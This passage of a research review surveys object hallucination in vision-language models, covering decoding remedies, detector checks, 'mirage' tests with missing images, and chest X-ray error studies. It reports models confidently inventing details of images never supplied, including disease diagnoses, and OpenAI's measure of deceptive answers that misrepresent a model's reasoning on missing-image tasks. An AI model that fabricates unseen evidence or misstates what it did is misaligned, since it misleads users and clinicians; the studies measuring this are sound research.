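The fraction a is larger when the old vector is more similar to vectors from hallucinated descriptions. ResOT applies this only to components outside the main directions of the accurate descriptions.

The remedy reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object by 14% to 47% compared with greedy decoding, depending on which of three older models used it. The models also performed as well or better on general tests, which supports the argument for repair over removal.

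Caption quality rose by an average of 28% on BLEU-1, a score for how many of a caption's words also appear in captions written by people. This doesn't rule out shorter answers as the explanation. COCO's human captions are usually a single sentence, so shortening a long description would often raise its BLEU-1 score.

### Checking each object

Another approach is to leave the model alone and check its answer afterwards. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, use a separate object detector that can search for anything described in text. For each object in a caption, the detector runs four searches with different wordings, such as "fork" and "a photo of fork". The program then combines two measures:

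score = √(match × location)

The match is the detector's average score across the four wordings. The location measure is high when the detector finds the same spot for all four wordings and that spot scores clearly higher than the next best one. A real fork might have a match of 0.40 and a location measure of 0.72, for a score of 0.54. A shadow that resembles a fork under only two of the wordings might get 0.30 and 0.21, for a score of 0.25. If the score is below a threshold, the program deletes the object from the caption or replaces it with a neutral phrase.

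Using a program to delete selected objects from LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 49.4% to 32.8%, and the share of object mentions that were of absent objects from 13.8% to 8.2%. The second figure matters more, because deleting objects at random would lower the first but leave the second about the same on average. For the second figure to fall this far, the program must have removed at least 44% of the mentions of absent objects. Ren and colleagues also made matched random deletions as a control, and conclude that the benefit comes from choosing the right objects and not just from shortening the caption.

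The program also rejects real objects. On POPE questions, it uses the detector's score to adjust the model's answer instead of deleting text. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 83.1% on the adversarial version but fell from 90.3% to 88.5% on the random one. The published scores imply that false "yes" answers to adversarial questions fell from about 31% to 14%, while the share of real objects that the model recognised fell from about 90% to 80%. For someone who wants to know whether there is an obstacle ahead, the additional missed objects could matter more than the reduction in false ones.

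This kind of check can only catch objects in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary is the same list of 80 objects that CHAIR uses, the check will miss a hallucinated napkin, and the CHAIR score won't count it.

A model can check its own description without a detector, but it may repeat its first mistake. A separate detector also makes mistakes, but they are less likely to match the model's. The detector's success also shows that many of the photographs contained enough information to reject the invented objects, but it doesn't show whether LLaVA's encoder lost that information or its decoder failed to use it.

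### Controls for a convincing trial

These trials suggest a set of controls, each of which rules out a different false explanation:

| Control | False explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding with and without the remedy | The remedy only made word choice less random |
| A constant added to the "yes" or "no" score | The remedy only changed how readily the model says "yes" |
| Random noise or random deletions of the same size | Any disturbance of that size would have worked |
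| Coverage and length, with a comparison at equal length | The model only said less |
| Corrected labels | The remedy only matched the annotators' mistakes |

The first control is very easy to add, and leaving it out explains much of the apparent success of contrastive decoding. The second matters even when a trial reports accuracy and F1, since both can rise while the model hallucinates more objects. A trial should therefore report false "yes" and false "no" answers separately. Yin and colleagues also recommend counting the correct answers that a remedy spoils, because a method that fixes 100 answers and spoils 90 has a net gain of only 10.

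A simple way to control for length in description tasks is to cut the untreated model's captions to the length of the treated model's. If the shortened captions match the treated model's in both hallucination and coverage, the remedy has no benefit beyond shortening captions. *Less is More* used a similar control.

Trials also need more photographs, or repeated runs. If each method produces 500 captions and about half mention an object that isn't in the photograph, a difference between two independent runs must be about six percentage points to be statistically significant. Using the same photographs for both methods usually makes the comparison more precise, but many published improvements are only one or two points. Several of the remedies above also worked much better on LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, than on newer models, so a result on LLaVA-1.5 alone is weak evidence about current models.

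These results are not enough to identify a cause, which would require sorting the errors by likely source before applying the remedy. The Princeton team's test with a blank grey image does this roughly, by distinguishing between objects the model would have named from the text alone and those that depend on the picture. A remedy that weakens the language prior should remove mostly the first kind, while a better encoder should remove mostly the second. A remedy that removes both kinds equally has probably just made the model more reluctant to name objects.

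## Tests in which the picture is missing or unreadable

Scoring a description of a photograph requires labels for what it shows, and these are often wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about a picture without supplying one. The correct response is to say that no image arrived, and any visual detail in the answer is invented. A weak vision encoder can't be the cause, because it has nothing to encode. In the odds account, the model has no visual evidence to weigh against its expectations, so a confident description can only come from those expectations.

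A model can give the right answer about a photograph it never received. If someone asks about the colour of the sky, "blue" will often match the photograph they meant to send. These tests also measure only whether a model reports missing input, which may have little to do with how often it mentions an object, such as a fork, that isn't in a photograph it has received.

### The Stanford Mirage study

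*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) defines a "mirage" as a confident description of an image that nobody supplied. To measure how common mirages are, the researchers wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions with ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, licence plates and circuit diagrams. Each model received only the text of a question, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5 then read each reply and counted it as a mirage unless the reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

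The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced. On average across the categories, they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. For most models, the rate rose to 90–100% when the researchers added instructions common in benchmark tests, including "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data."

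The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate reading "BYR 3342" and a crowd of ninety-eight people. When asked to name the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

These results come from the programming interfaces that developers use. Replies that the image was missing were more common in the companies' ordinary chat products, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message raised the mirage rate to a level similar to that in the programming interfaces. This matters because software might add such a line even when the image fails to upload.

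Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal results and refusals combined, and the common ones included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The wording of the request probably contributed to this. The model was told that there was one attachment and asked for a "final diagnosis", which people seldom request for something healthy.

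### Answering benchmark questions without the pictures

If models can invent a picture, they may also be able to answer test questions without one. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six benchmarks with and without their images or video frames, and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and medical benchmarks tended to have the highest.

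This ratio gives models credit for lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA, a set of medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 got 44% right without images and 65.5% with them, for a mirage score of 67%. Random guessing would get 20% right, and the model kept only about half of its advantage over that baseline when the images were removed.

The study also reports that accuracy without images was always higher than the additional accuracy from supplying them. Its counts for Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA slightly contradict this, since the model got 38% right without images and the images added 40 points. These counts come from a later part of the study, so they may reflect a separate run.

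In that later part, the researchers removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of the questions on each of three benchmarks. On the reduced version of MicroVQA, which asks about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The procedure removes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck as well as those that don't need the image, and it keeps questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. The remaining questions are therefore unusually hard, as well as more dependent on the image.

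Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show how much luck can matter. They gave five commercial and open models 4,751 questions without images. At least one model answered correctly on 61% of the multiple-choice questions, which is less than the 70% expected from five models guessing at random. On open-ended questions, where guessing rarely works, at least one model was correct 17.5% of the time. Including the images raised accuracy by 77 points on questions about scanned documents but by only one point on MedXpertQA.

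#### The text-only chest X-ray model

In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues trained a language model that can't take images, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large collection of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On test questions it hadn't seen, the model beat all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and did more than 10% better than radiologists on average. It also wrote explanations that resembled descriptions of real X-rays.

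The model can't have diagnosed anything from the X-rays, so it must have learned patterns in the questions and answer options. Unlike the radiologists, it had studied 100,000 examples of how the test's writers phrase a right answer. The result is strong evidence that a model can score high on ReXVQA without using the X-rays, but it doesn't show that the vision-language models ignored them.

#### Telling the model to guess

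To find questions that don't need an image, developers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with simply leaving the image out. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse with the instruction in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two.

They suggest that a model works in two ways. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the question, and when it behaves as if an image were present, it also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark. But the word "guess" might simply make the model put less effort into reasoning. A useful control would tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to work out the answer as carefully as possible. Either way, asking models to guess probably underestimates how many questions they can answer without images.

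### OpenAI's missing-image test

Several months earlier, OpenAI had run a similar test using questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers, with all the charts removed. It measured how often responses were deceptive, meaning they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the rate was 87% for OpenAI's older reasoning model o3 and 9% for GPT-5 Thinking.

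OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Thinking on cases like these. It gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. The tasks included web browsing with broken tools, coding jobs with insurmountable obstacles, and questions about missing images. The fall from 87% to 9% is good evidence that a developer can train a model to admit that an image is missing, although the two models also differ in other ways.

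The improvement didn't last. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported results for the next two versions, separating questions with strict rules for the answer's format from those with lenient ones. All the models in the table are the "Thinking" versions, except o3:

| Model | August test | December test, strict format | December test, lenient format |
|---|---|---|---|
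| o3 | 87% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 9% | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI attributes part of GPT-5.2's high rate to the model obeying instructions such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to say that the chart is missing. The format can't fully explain the rate, because GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 under lenient rules. GPT-5.2 got worse at reporting a missing image even though OpenAI's estimate of deception in ordinary ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2.

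There is little evidence on newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) measures deception on typical ChatGPT prompts but gives no rate for missing images. Ahmed and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 without images, but 79% of its replies were empty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a score of 93.8% for handling missing context, compared with 80.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is only indirect evidence, because the missing context may not be an image. None of these tests covers a model released since mid-2026.

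### Why the rates differ so much

Stanford's rate of more than 60% and OpenAI's 9% aren't directly comparable, even though both studies included GPT-5. The Stanford figure is an average over many kinds of questions, and some of the GPT models ran with reasoning turned off. OpenAI's figure is for one reasoning model on questions about charts.

The type of question affects how often models answer without a picture. When Ahmed and colleagues removed the images, their five models gave a substantive answer to 86% of multiple-choice questions about microscope images and almost never declined. On questions about text in photographs, they answered 33%, declined 49%, and returned empty replies to the rest. A model can pick from a list of options, but it has little basis for guessing what a sign says. Chart questions are probably more like the questions about text in photographs. But Phantom-0 is entirely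 open-ended and includes questions about printed text, so question type can't explain the whole gap.

Prompts can have an effect just as large. Ahmed and colleagues tested the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B with black images and with images unrelated to the question. It answered as if it had the right image in 45% of cases, and in 90% when they told it to answer the same questions directly. But GPT-5.1's rate was the same with strict and lenient formats, so some models are much more sensitive to such instructions than others.

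Differences in scoring probably matter less. The Stanford judge accepted any reply that expressed uncertainty. According to OpenAI's December report, its test measures whether the model attempts an answer, so a hedged guess would count as a failure. If OpenAI used the same rule in August, its scoring was stricter than Stanford's and can't explain its lower rate.

Ahmed and colleagues also compared automatic judges with human judges on 420 replies. The mirage rate was 49% according to a judge that used the Stanford instructions but ran on GPT-4o-mini, and 25% according to the human judges. They disagreed mostly on unrelated images, where a reply could correctly describe the wrong picture. They agreed well on black images, which supports Phantom-0's use of this method.

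GPT-5 Thinking's low rate is most likely due to its training, which included requests with the image removed, like those in the CharXiv test. Phantom-0 covers a wider range of subjects and is less like the training OpenAI describes. The later rise to 34% and then 54% or more shows that further development can easily undo this kind of training.

### Pressure to read an unreadable detail

The questions in Phantom-0 are leading because they assume that there is an image. In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to increasing pressure when there is an image but the requested detail is missing or unreadable. They generated 600 pictures for a test called Ghost-100, including name badges with unreadable names and clocks without hands. Three small open models answered five versions of each request, and people judged whether the answers invented the missing detail.

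The mildest version is a yes-or-no question about whether the name on a badge is clearly visible. The second is a polite request to try to transcribe the name, and the third is a request for an accurate transcription. In the fourth, the model is "required" to provide the name, and in the fifth it must do so immediately, "without refusal, explanation, or deviation".

For one badge, the answers to the five versions were "No", a guess that the name began with "Nat", "NATL GEOGRAPHIC", "NATURAL", and a refusal to disclose the name for privacy reasons. All three models invented answers much more often in the second version than in the first. The rate later fell at a different level of pressure in each model, at the third version for Qwen3-VL-8B, the fourth for Qwen2-VL-7B, and only at the fifth for MiniCPM-V 2.6.

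Hong and colleagues suggest that a hostile tone triggers the models' safety training, which makes them refuse, while demands about the form of the answer don't trigger it. The badge example is consistent with the claim about tone. The test counts a refusal on privacy grounds as a success, as it does recognising that the name is unreadable, but the refusal would leave a user believing that the badge had a readable name.

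The sharp rise at the start may have little to do with tone. The first version asks whether the name is visible, and the others assume that it is. Changing "Is the name visible?" to "What is the name?" would probably make models invent more answers, even in the same tone. The published prompts for badges and clocks also don't vary the format separately from the tone. Only the mildest version, which requires a yes or no, and the harshest, which bans explanations, restrict the form of the answer. OpenAI's comparison of strict and lenient formats is better evidence of the effect of format.

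The ground truth is less certain when the image is unreadable than when there is no image. In one example, a model read a distorted watch as 3:13 in response to four different requests. It may have invented the same time repeatedly, or the image generator may have left marks that look like those digits. Such errors are also mistakes in reading text or clocks rather than object hallucinations in the narrow sense, though the pressure to give an answer is similar.

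### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues argue that standard training gives a model little reason to admit that an image is missing. They begin with the training loss, the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. Compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference in their average loss is

H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

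where H measures the uncertainty that remains about the answer. Suppose the wording of a yes-or-no question makes "yes" 90% likely and the image settles the matter. Ignoring the image then costs about 0.33 on average. If the wording gives no clue, ignoring the image costs 0.69. The more predictable the questions are, the less a model loses by not looking.

This explains why a model might neglect images, but even a model that uses every image perfectly could invent one when none is provided. Their other, more direct argument is that standard training data doesn't include questions with missing or mismatched images, so training doesn't penalise the model for answering them. They suggest that the model then responds as if it had received a typical image for that question. This would also help explain the alarming diagnoses in the Stanford study, because people tend to collect and publish medical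 images that show something wrong.

Their remedy is to show each training question with four different images. With the right image, the model learns to give the answer. With a black image, a wrong image of the same kind or a wrong image of another kind, it learns to decline. The table shows what happened when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different parts of this data. The first three columns of figures are mirage rates, and the last is the share of questions with the right image that the model failed to answer:

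| Training | Black image | Wrong image, same kind | Wrong image, other kind | Failed to answer with right image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Right and black images | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Right images, plus unanswerable text questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds of image | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

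Training only on the right images made mirages almost universal, which supports the argument that ordinary training encourages them. However, the training answers were very short, typically three tokens, so the model may also have learned to reply without commenting on the image.

The row for black images shows that the model learned to decline when the image was black but still answered more than nine in ten questions about a wrong image. A company that trains a model to report missing images shouldn't assume it will also report a photograph of the wrong patient or an old screenshot. Wrong images are hardest to detect when they are the same kind as the right one, since one patient's chest X-ray looks much like another's.

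The full method adds a first stage that trains the connecting layer to match questions with the right images. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the method reduced the overall mirage rate from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. But the models also decline questions they could have answered. In four runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model failed to answer between 3.5% and 25% of questions that came with the right image, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most unnecessary refusals.

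The software that calls the model can check whether an image is attached before it sends the question, which is much simpler than training the model to handle missing images. Training is more useful for unrelated or unreadable images, which such a check would let through.

### Whether mirages are hallucinations

Asadi and colleagues argue that mirages are different from hallucinations. In their account, a hallucinating model adds false details to a real situation, such as an extra fork on a plate in the image. In a mirage, the whole situation is false, because the model behaves as if it had received an image. They also point out that a model can produce a correct answer with sound reasoning during a mirage, so checking answers won't necessarily reveal it.

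The second point is a good reason to use a separate word, because accuracy can't detect mirages and a test has to remove or change the image to find them. The first point is weaker. The model doesn't create the false situation alone, because the user has already asked about "this chest X-ray". The distinction also describes the model's input more than what went wrong inside the model. The extra fork and the imaginary X-ray could both come from the same tendency to rely on expectation when there is little or no visual evidence. The statement "there is a fork in the image" is also false whether the image shows an empty table or doesn't exist.

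Training results give some support for the distinction. When Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on an existing dataset for teaching models to reject false claims about real images, the model's mirage rate was still 74%. Their own method barely changed accuracy on HallusionBench, which tests whether answers depend on the image (56.2% before training and 56.7% after). Reducing one problem therefore doesn't automatically reduce the other, even if they share a cause. It makes sense to measure them separately, and a low mirage rate isn't evidence that a model describes real photographs accurately.

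### Looking for mirages inside the model

A model that has the image might also ignore it and give a mirage-like answer based on the text. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this from the internal states of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

Researchers had each model answer every question with and without the image, then labelled the answers given with the image. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model responded without the image that it couldn't answer. They also reworded each question four times. This sometimes changed the label, so they could build pairs of answers about the same image with opposite labels.

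On these pairs, a simple classifier identified the label of a single answer 72% of the time for Ovis and 61% for Qwen, where chance is 50%. A classifier that used the difference between the two internal states in a pair reached 92% and 77%. The second classifier is less useful in practice, because a system checking one answer doesn't have a matching answer with the opposite label. Ahmed and colleagues tried the published method as a detector on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With it, the mirage rate was 13%, compared with 6% after training on all four kinds of image, and accuracy on real images was also lower.

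Another difficulty is that the labels can be wrong. Suppose a model uses a photograph of a blue sky to answer "blue", then gives the same answer without the photograph. The method labels the first answer mirage-like, even though it was based on the image. The classifiers may therefore be partly detecting how easily a question can be answered from its text alone. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the label is only a stand-in for what the model did.

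They propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers directly from patterns in the text. In the other, it forms an internal representation of a false image and answers from that. Cleaning up benchmark questions would help with the first kind but not the second. Their main evidence is that the classifiers worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions with little helpful text, and less well where the text is more helpful.

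That pattern is consistent with two mechanisms but doesn't establish them, because benchmarks differ in many other ways. The researchers found no signal in the vision encoder or connecting layer. This is unavoidable in the matched pairs, because both members of a pair use the same image, and these parts normally process it without reading the question. A more direct test would be to change the supposed false image inside the decoder and check whether the answer changes with it.

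## Tests on medical images

In radiology, a hallucinated object is a finding that a report describes but the image doesn't show. A model might report a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on an X-ray of a healthy chest, and a doctor who trusted the report could insert an unnecessary chest tube. Medical papers usually call this error fabrication. The opposite error is omission, such as failing to mention a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), which could delay treatment.

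Medical researchers often count both fabricated and missed findings as hallucinations, although only fabrication is object hallucination in the narrow sense. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026), for example, includes omissions of significant findings as well as cases in which GPT-4V reported pleural effusions on normal X-rays. A combined rate doesn't show how often a model makes each kind of error.

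### Error rates on chest X-rays

*HalluCXR*, from May 2026, tested six models on 856 chest X-rays from 220 patients. Each model answered three questions about every X-ray, for 15,408 answers in all. The first question asked for a description of all visible findings, the second asked whether one particular finding was present, and the third asked for a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the image. Five of the models write free text. The sixth, BiomedCLIP, only compares the image with the names of findings and lists those that match well enough.

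A program searched each answer for 12 kinds of finding, allowing for phrases such as "no evidence of". It compared the result with labels that another program had extracted from the radiologist's original report. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the model added or left out at least one finding:

| Model | All answers | Normal X-rays only | Description | One finding, yes or no | Differential diagnosis |
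|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 61.9% | 7.6% | 79.1% | 27.6% | 79.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 67.1% | 69.3% | 81.7% | 20.9% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.1% | 54.0% | 86.9% | 29.8% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.2% | 89.1% | 95.7% | 20.8% | 97.2% |
| InternVL2 | 76.6% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 33.9% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 82.3% | 43.4% | 83.2% | 65.0% | 98.8% |

The overall rates of 61.9% to 82.3% include omissions. They are also high because a single mistake makes the whole answer count as wrong, as with scores for whole captions.

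Normal X-rays have no findings to omit, so they test only for fabrication. The models differed much more on these X-rays than they did overall. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash had almost the same overall rate, but Gemini invented at least one finding in 89% of its answers about normal X-rays, compared with 54% for GPT-5.1. BiomedCLIP seldom invented anything on a normal X-ray, but it made errors on 81% of X-rays with exactly one finding. Across all X-rays, the models together made 22,560 fabrications, 13,542 omissions and about 8,800 other errors, such as placing a real finding on the wrong side.

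#### How serious the errors were

The researchers also had a Gemini model grade the severity of errors from every model except GPT-5.1, for which they used the keyword program. The most severe grade was for errors that could lead to the wrong treatment or a missed finding. Depending on the model, 33% to 76% of answers about normal X-rays contained an error this severe.

*HalluCXR* concludes that the most severe hallucinations occur on normal X-rays, with 51.9% in the top severity grade compared with 27.4% to 43.8% for other X-rays. Those percentages seem to describe individual errors, because the share of answers with a severe error follows a different pattern. Averaged over the six models, that share was 58% for normal X-rays and 65% for X-rays with one finding. An invented disease may well be more serious in a patient who has none, but only Gemini 3 Flash had its highest share of answers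 with severe errors on normal X-rays.

The judge also over-reported errors. In a check of 210 answers, it flagged 34 of the 38 that people considered free of hallucination. It reported severe errors in 33% of BiomedCLIP's answers about normal X-rays, while the keyword program found a fabrication in fewer than 8%. The judge looked for more kinds of error, but the gap is too large to accept its severity figures without question.

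*RadMatch* (2026) planted errors in chest and abdomen reports and had four radiologists look for them. The researchers meant every error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists graded 71% of the hallucinations they found as insignificant. An added finding is often harmless, such as a minor abnormality that would need no treatment. Others, such as a false report of a collapsed lung, are dangerous, so the number of hallucinations is a poor measure of the harm they would cause.

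#### Common and rare findings

In *HalluCXR*, models most often invented lung opacity (a hazy or white area), pleural effusion and an enlarged heart, with fabrication rates of 24% to 30%. These were also the three most common findings in the sample. The models most often missed rarer findings, overlooking 71% of collapsed lungs, 75% of fractures and 80% of cases in which the central part of the chest looked enlarged.

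The odds account predicts this pattern for findings that were common or rare in training. But rare findings may also be harder to see, since a fractured rib can be a faint line while an enlarged heart fills much of the picture. The sample had only 18 X-rays with fractures and 21 with collapsed lungs, so these rates are rough. Comparing common and rare findings that are equally visible would be a better test.

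#### Stated confidence

Every question ended with a request for a confidence percentage. Qwen2-VL wrote 100% in 89% of its answers, and 73.6% of those answers contained an error, so a doctor would learn almost nothing from its percentages. Its expected calibration error was 0.725, compared with 0.411 for GPT-5.1, 0.282 for LLaVA-NeXT and 0.113 for Gemini 3 Flash.

Gemini's low figure is puzzling because 71% of its answers were wrong. If the figure covered all its answers, Gemini's average stated confidence was at most about 40%. The figure may cover only some of them. The researchers extracted the confidence percentages automatically, and they excluded InternVL2 because too few of its answers had a readable percentage.

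The measure also penalizes long answers. A model could be right about each finding 90% of the time, report 90% confidence, and still make an error in most of its long descriptions. Asking for a separate percentage for each finding would show whether the model's confidence tended to be lower on the findings it got wrong.

### Question type and answer length

The five models that write text made errors in 96.5% to 98.8% of their differential diagnoses, while error rates on yes-or-no questions ranged from 20.8% to 65.0%. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that asking about one finding at a time is safer, because a differential diagnosis could involve all 12 findings and a yes-or-no question involves only one.

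A differential diagnosis is also supposed to include possibilities that turn out to be wrong. A doctor who lists pneumonia and heart failure as explanations for a hazy area hasn't made a mistake if the patient has only one of them. The keyword program allows for negation but apparently not for hedging, so it would probably count "this could be pneumonia" as a fabrication if the label didn't include pneumonia. Errors on this question are nearly universal partly because it asks for a differential diagnosis.

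The low error rates on yes-or-no questions are misleading too. The right answer was "yes" 79% of the time, so a model that always said "yes" would be wrong about 21% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT had error rates of 20.8% and 20.9%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging two shares:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of present findings confirmed + share of absent findings denied)

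A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. LLaVA-NeXT and Gemini 3 Flash made the fewest errors but scored 50.0% and 52.7%, so they were reporting almost any disease that the question mentioned. Qwen2-VL had the opposite bias and denied 79% of the findings that were present. GPT-5.1 made more errors than LLaVA-NeXT and Gemini 3 Flash but scored 74.2%.

The type of question also explains much of the link between length and error. Answers with errors averaged 1,297 characters, and answers without errors averaged 402. A wrong answer was longer than a right one 78% of the time. Answers to yes-or-no questions were short and more often right, while differential diagnoses were long and nearly always wrong. Long answers also tend to mention more findings, and each is another chance for error, as in the earlier experiments on photographs.

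In the same comparison within each type of question, ranking answers by length placed the wrong one higher 79% of the time for differential diagnoses, 65% for descriptions and 45% for yes-or-no questions, where chance is 50%. The 79% is probably due in large part to BiomedCLIP, whose lists averaged only 128 characters. Based on the published error rates, BiomedCLIP gave about two thirds of the error-free answers to the differential-diagnosis question, so length was largely separating its answers from those of the other five models.

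A hospital could still use length to decide which answers to check first. *HalluCXR* suggests a threshold of 745 characters, which would catch 69% of the answers with errors and flag 11% of those without. It would flag most full descriptions and few yes-or-no answers, so checking every full description would give almost the same result.

### How reliable the labels are

The labels in *HalluCXR* come from radiologists' reports, not from an independent examination of the patient. Radiologists may leave out a minor or long-standing abnormality, and a model that correctly mentions it would be marked as having fabricated it. *HalluCXR* didn't penalise models for mentioning findings that the radiologist had called uncertain, and counting those findings as absent raised the error rates by no more than 1.6 points. The program that extracts the labels can also misread a report, which matters most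 for rare findings.

The keyword program's results closely matched human annotations of 250 answers. However, the annotators were the paper's two authors, who have training in clinical informatics, and the comparison can't reveal mistakes in the labels themselves. A stronger check would be for several radiologists to re-examine the X-rays without seeing the original reports.

The three freely downloadable language-based models ran in a compressed form that stores each parameter in four bits. This can reduce accuracy, so their results may understate what the full versions can do. All the X-rays were frontal views from one institution, and the models didn't receive the patient's history or earlier images. None of the answers affected anyone's treatment. The results are strong evidence against using these general-purpose models unaided, but they don't show how often a hospital's reporting system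 would invent a finding.

### Combining several models

Different models make different mistakes, so the researchers tried accepting a finding only if enough of the six models reported it:

| Models that must agree | Absent findings reported | Real findings missed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 32.9% | 12.4% |
| At least 2 | 14.9% | 30.0% |
| At least 3 | 5.4% | 53.0% |
| At least 4 | 0.8% | 72.7% |
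| At least 5 | 0.0% | 80.8% |
| All 6 | 0.0% | 85.1% |

Requiring three votes instead of one reduced fabrication by 83.6%, but it also missed more than half of the real findings. Another version, which weighted each vote by the model's record on that finding, reduced fabrication by 84.8% and missed 51.9% of the real findings.

These reductions are relative to a system that reports every finding mentioned by any of six models, which nobody would use. A single model is a fairer comparison, and its average can be worked out from the table. Adding up the shares of absent findings with at least one vote, at least two votes and so on gives the average number of votes per absent finding. Dividing by six gives the average rate for one model:

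(32.9% + 14.9% + 5.4% + 0.8% + 0% + 0%) / 6 = 9.0%

The same calculation shows that the average model missed 55.7% of real findings. Requiring three votes therefore reduced fabrication by about 40% compared with the average model. This is a smaller reduction than the one in the paper, but the share of missed findings also fell slightly.

The ensemble that gave more weight to better-calibrated models had the best overall balance, missing 35.8% of real findings and reporting 9.9% of absent ones. About ten of the 12 findings are absent from a typical X-ray, so it still invented roughly one finding per answer, and half of the findings it reported were wrong. *HalluCXR* therefore proposes ensembles as a filter before a radiologist's review, not as a replacement for it.

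Another option is to check a finished report against the image. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (November 2026) trained a language model to compare reports with scores from an image-analysis program. On the paper's own test set, the model caught 97.7% of the inconsistencies and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the consistent cases. Fixed rules using the same scores caught 85.5% and wrongly flagged 24.4%. According to the paper, these results don't establish how well the method would work on new patients.

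### Specialised models

Models built for radiology do much better in some tests, though they vary widely. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, compared five of them with radiologists' original reports on 478 emergency patients in Seoul. Every patient also had a CT scan on the same day, which shows the chest in far more detail. The table uses the scans to check two findings:

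| Source of report | Lung opacity found | Lung opacity falsely reported | Collapsed lungs found | Collapsed lungs falsely reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 60.7% | 14.9% | 7 of 9 | 1 of 469 |
| AIRead | 77.8% | 29.4% | 7 of 9 | 0 of 469 |
| Lingshu | 16.3% | 10.9% | 0 of 9 | 2 of 469 |
| MAIRA-2 | 51.4% | 17.2% | 5 of 9 | 2 of 469 |
| MedGemma | 76.7% | 52.5% | 2 of 9 | 9 of 469 |
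| MedVersa | 39.3% | 13.1% | 4 of 9 | 3 of 469 |

False reports of a collapsed lung were rare for every model, while false reports of lung opacity were common. A single fabrication rate would hide this difference, which matters because a report of a collapsed lung can lead to an immediate procedure.

Three chest radiologists also rated the reports without knowing who or what had written them. They found an unacceptable and clinically significant miss in 5.3% of ratings for AIRead, 13.9% for the original radiologists, and 16.8% to 43.0% for the other models. But AIRead falsely reported lung opacity about twice as often as the original radiologists did. At least one author is affiliated with Soombit.ai, the company that makes AIRead.

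The comparison may be unfair to the radiologists. Their reports had a median length of five words, so they may have left out findings they had seen. A strike by junior doctors also left senior radiologists with extra work during part of the study. However, some radiologists may have seen the CT scan before finishing their report.

Lim and colleagues also report "hallucination" rates of 0.3% for AIRead and 5.4% to 17.4% for the other models. These rates aren't comparable with the fabrication rates in *HalluCXR* because they cover statements that nobody could derive from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier image that the model never received. Such statements are more like the diagnoses from absent scans in the Stanford study than a false report of a collapsed lung.

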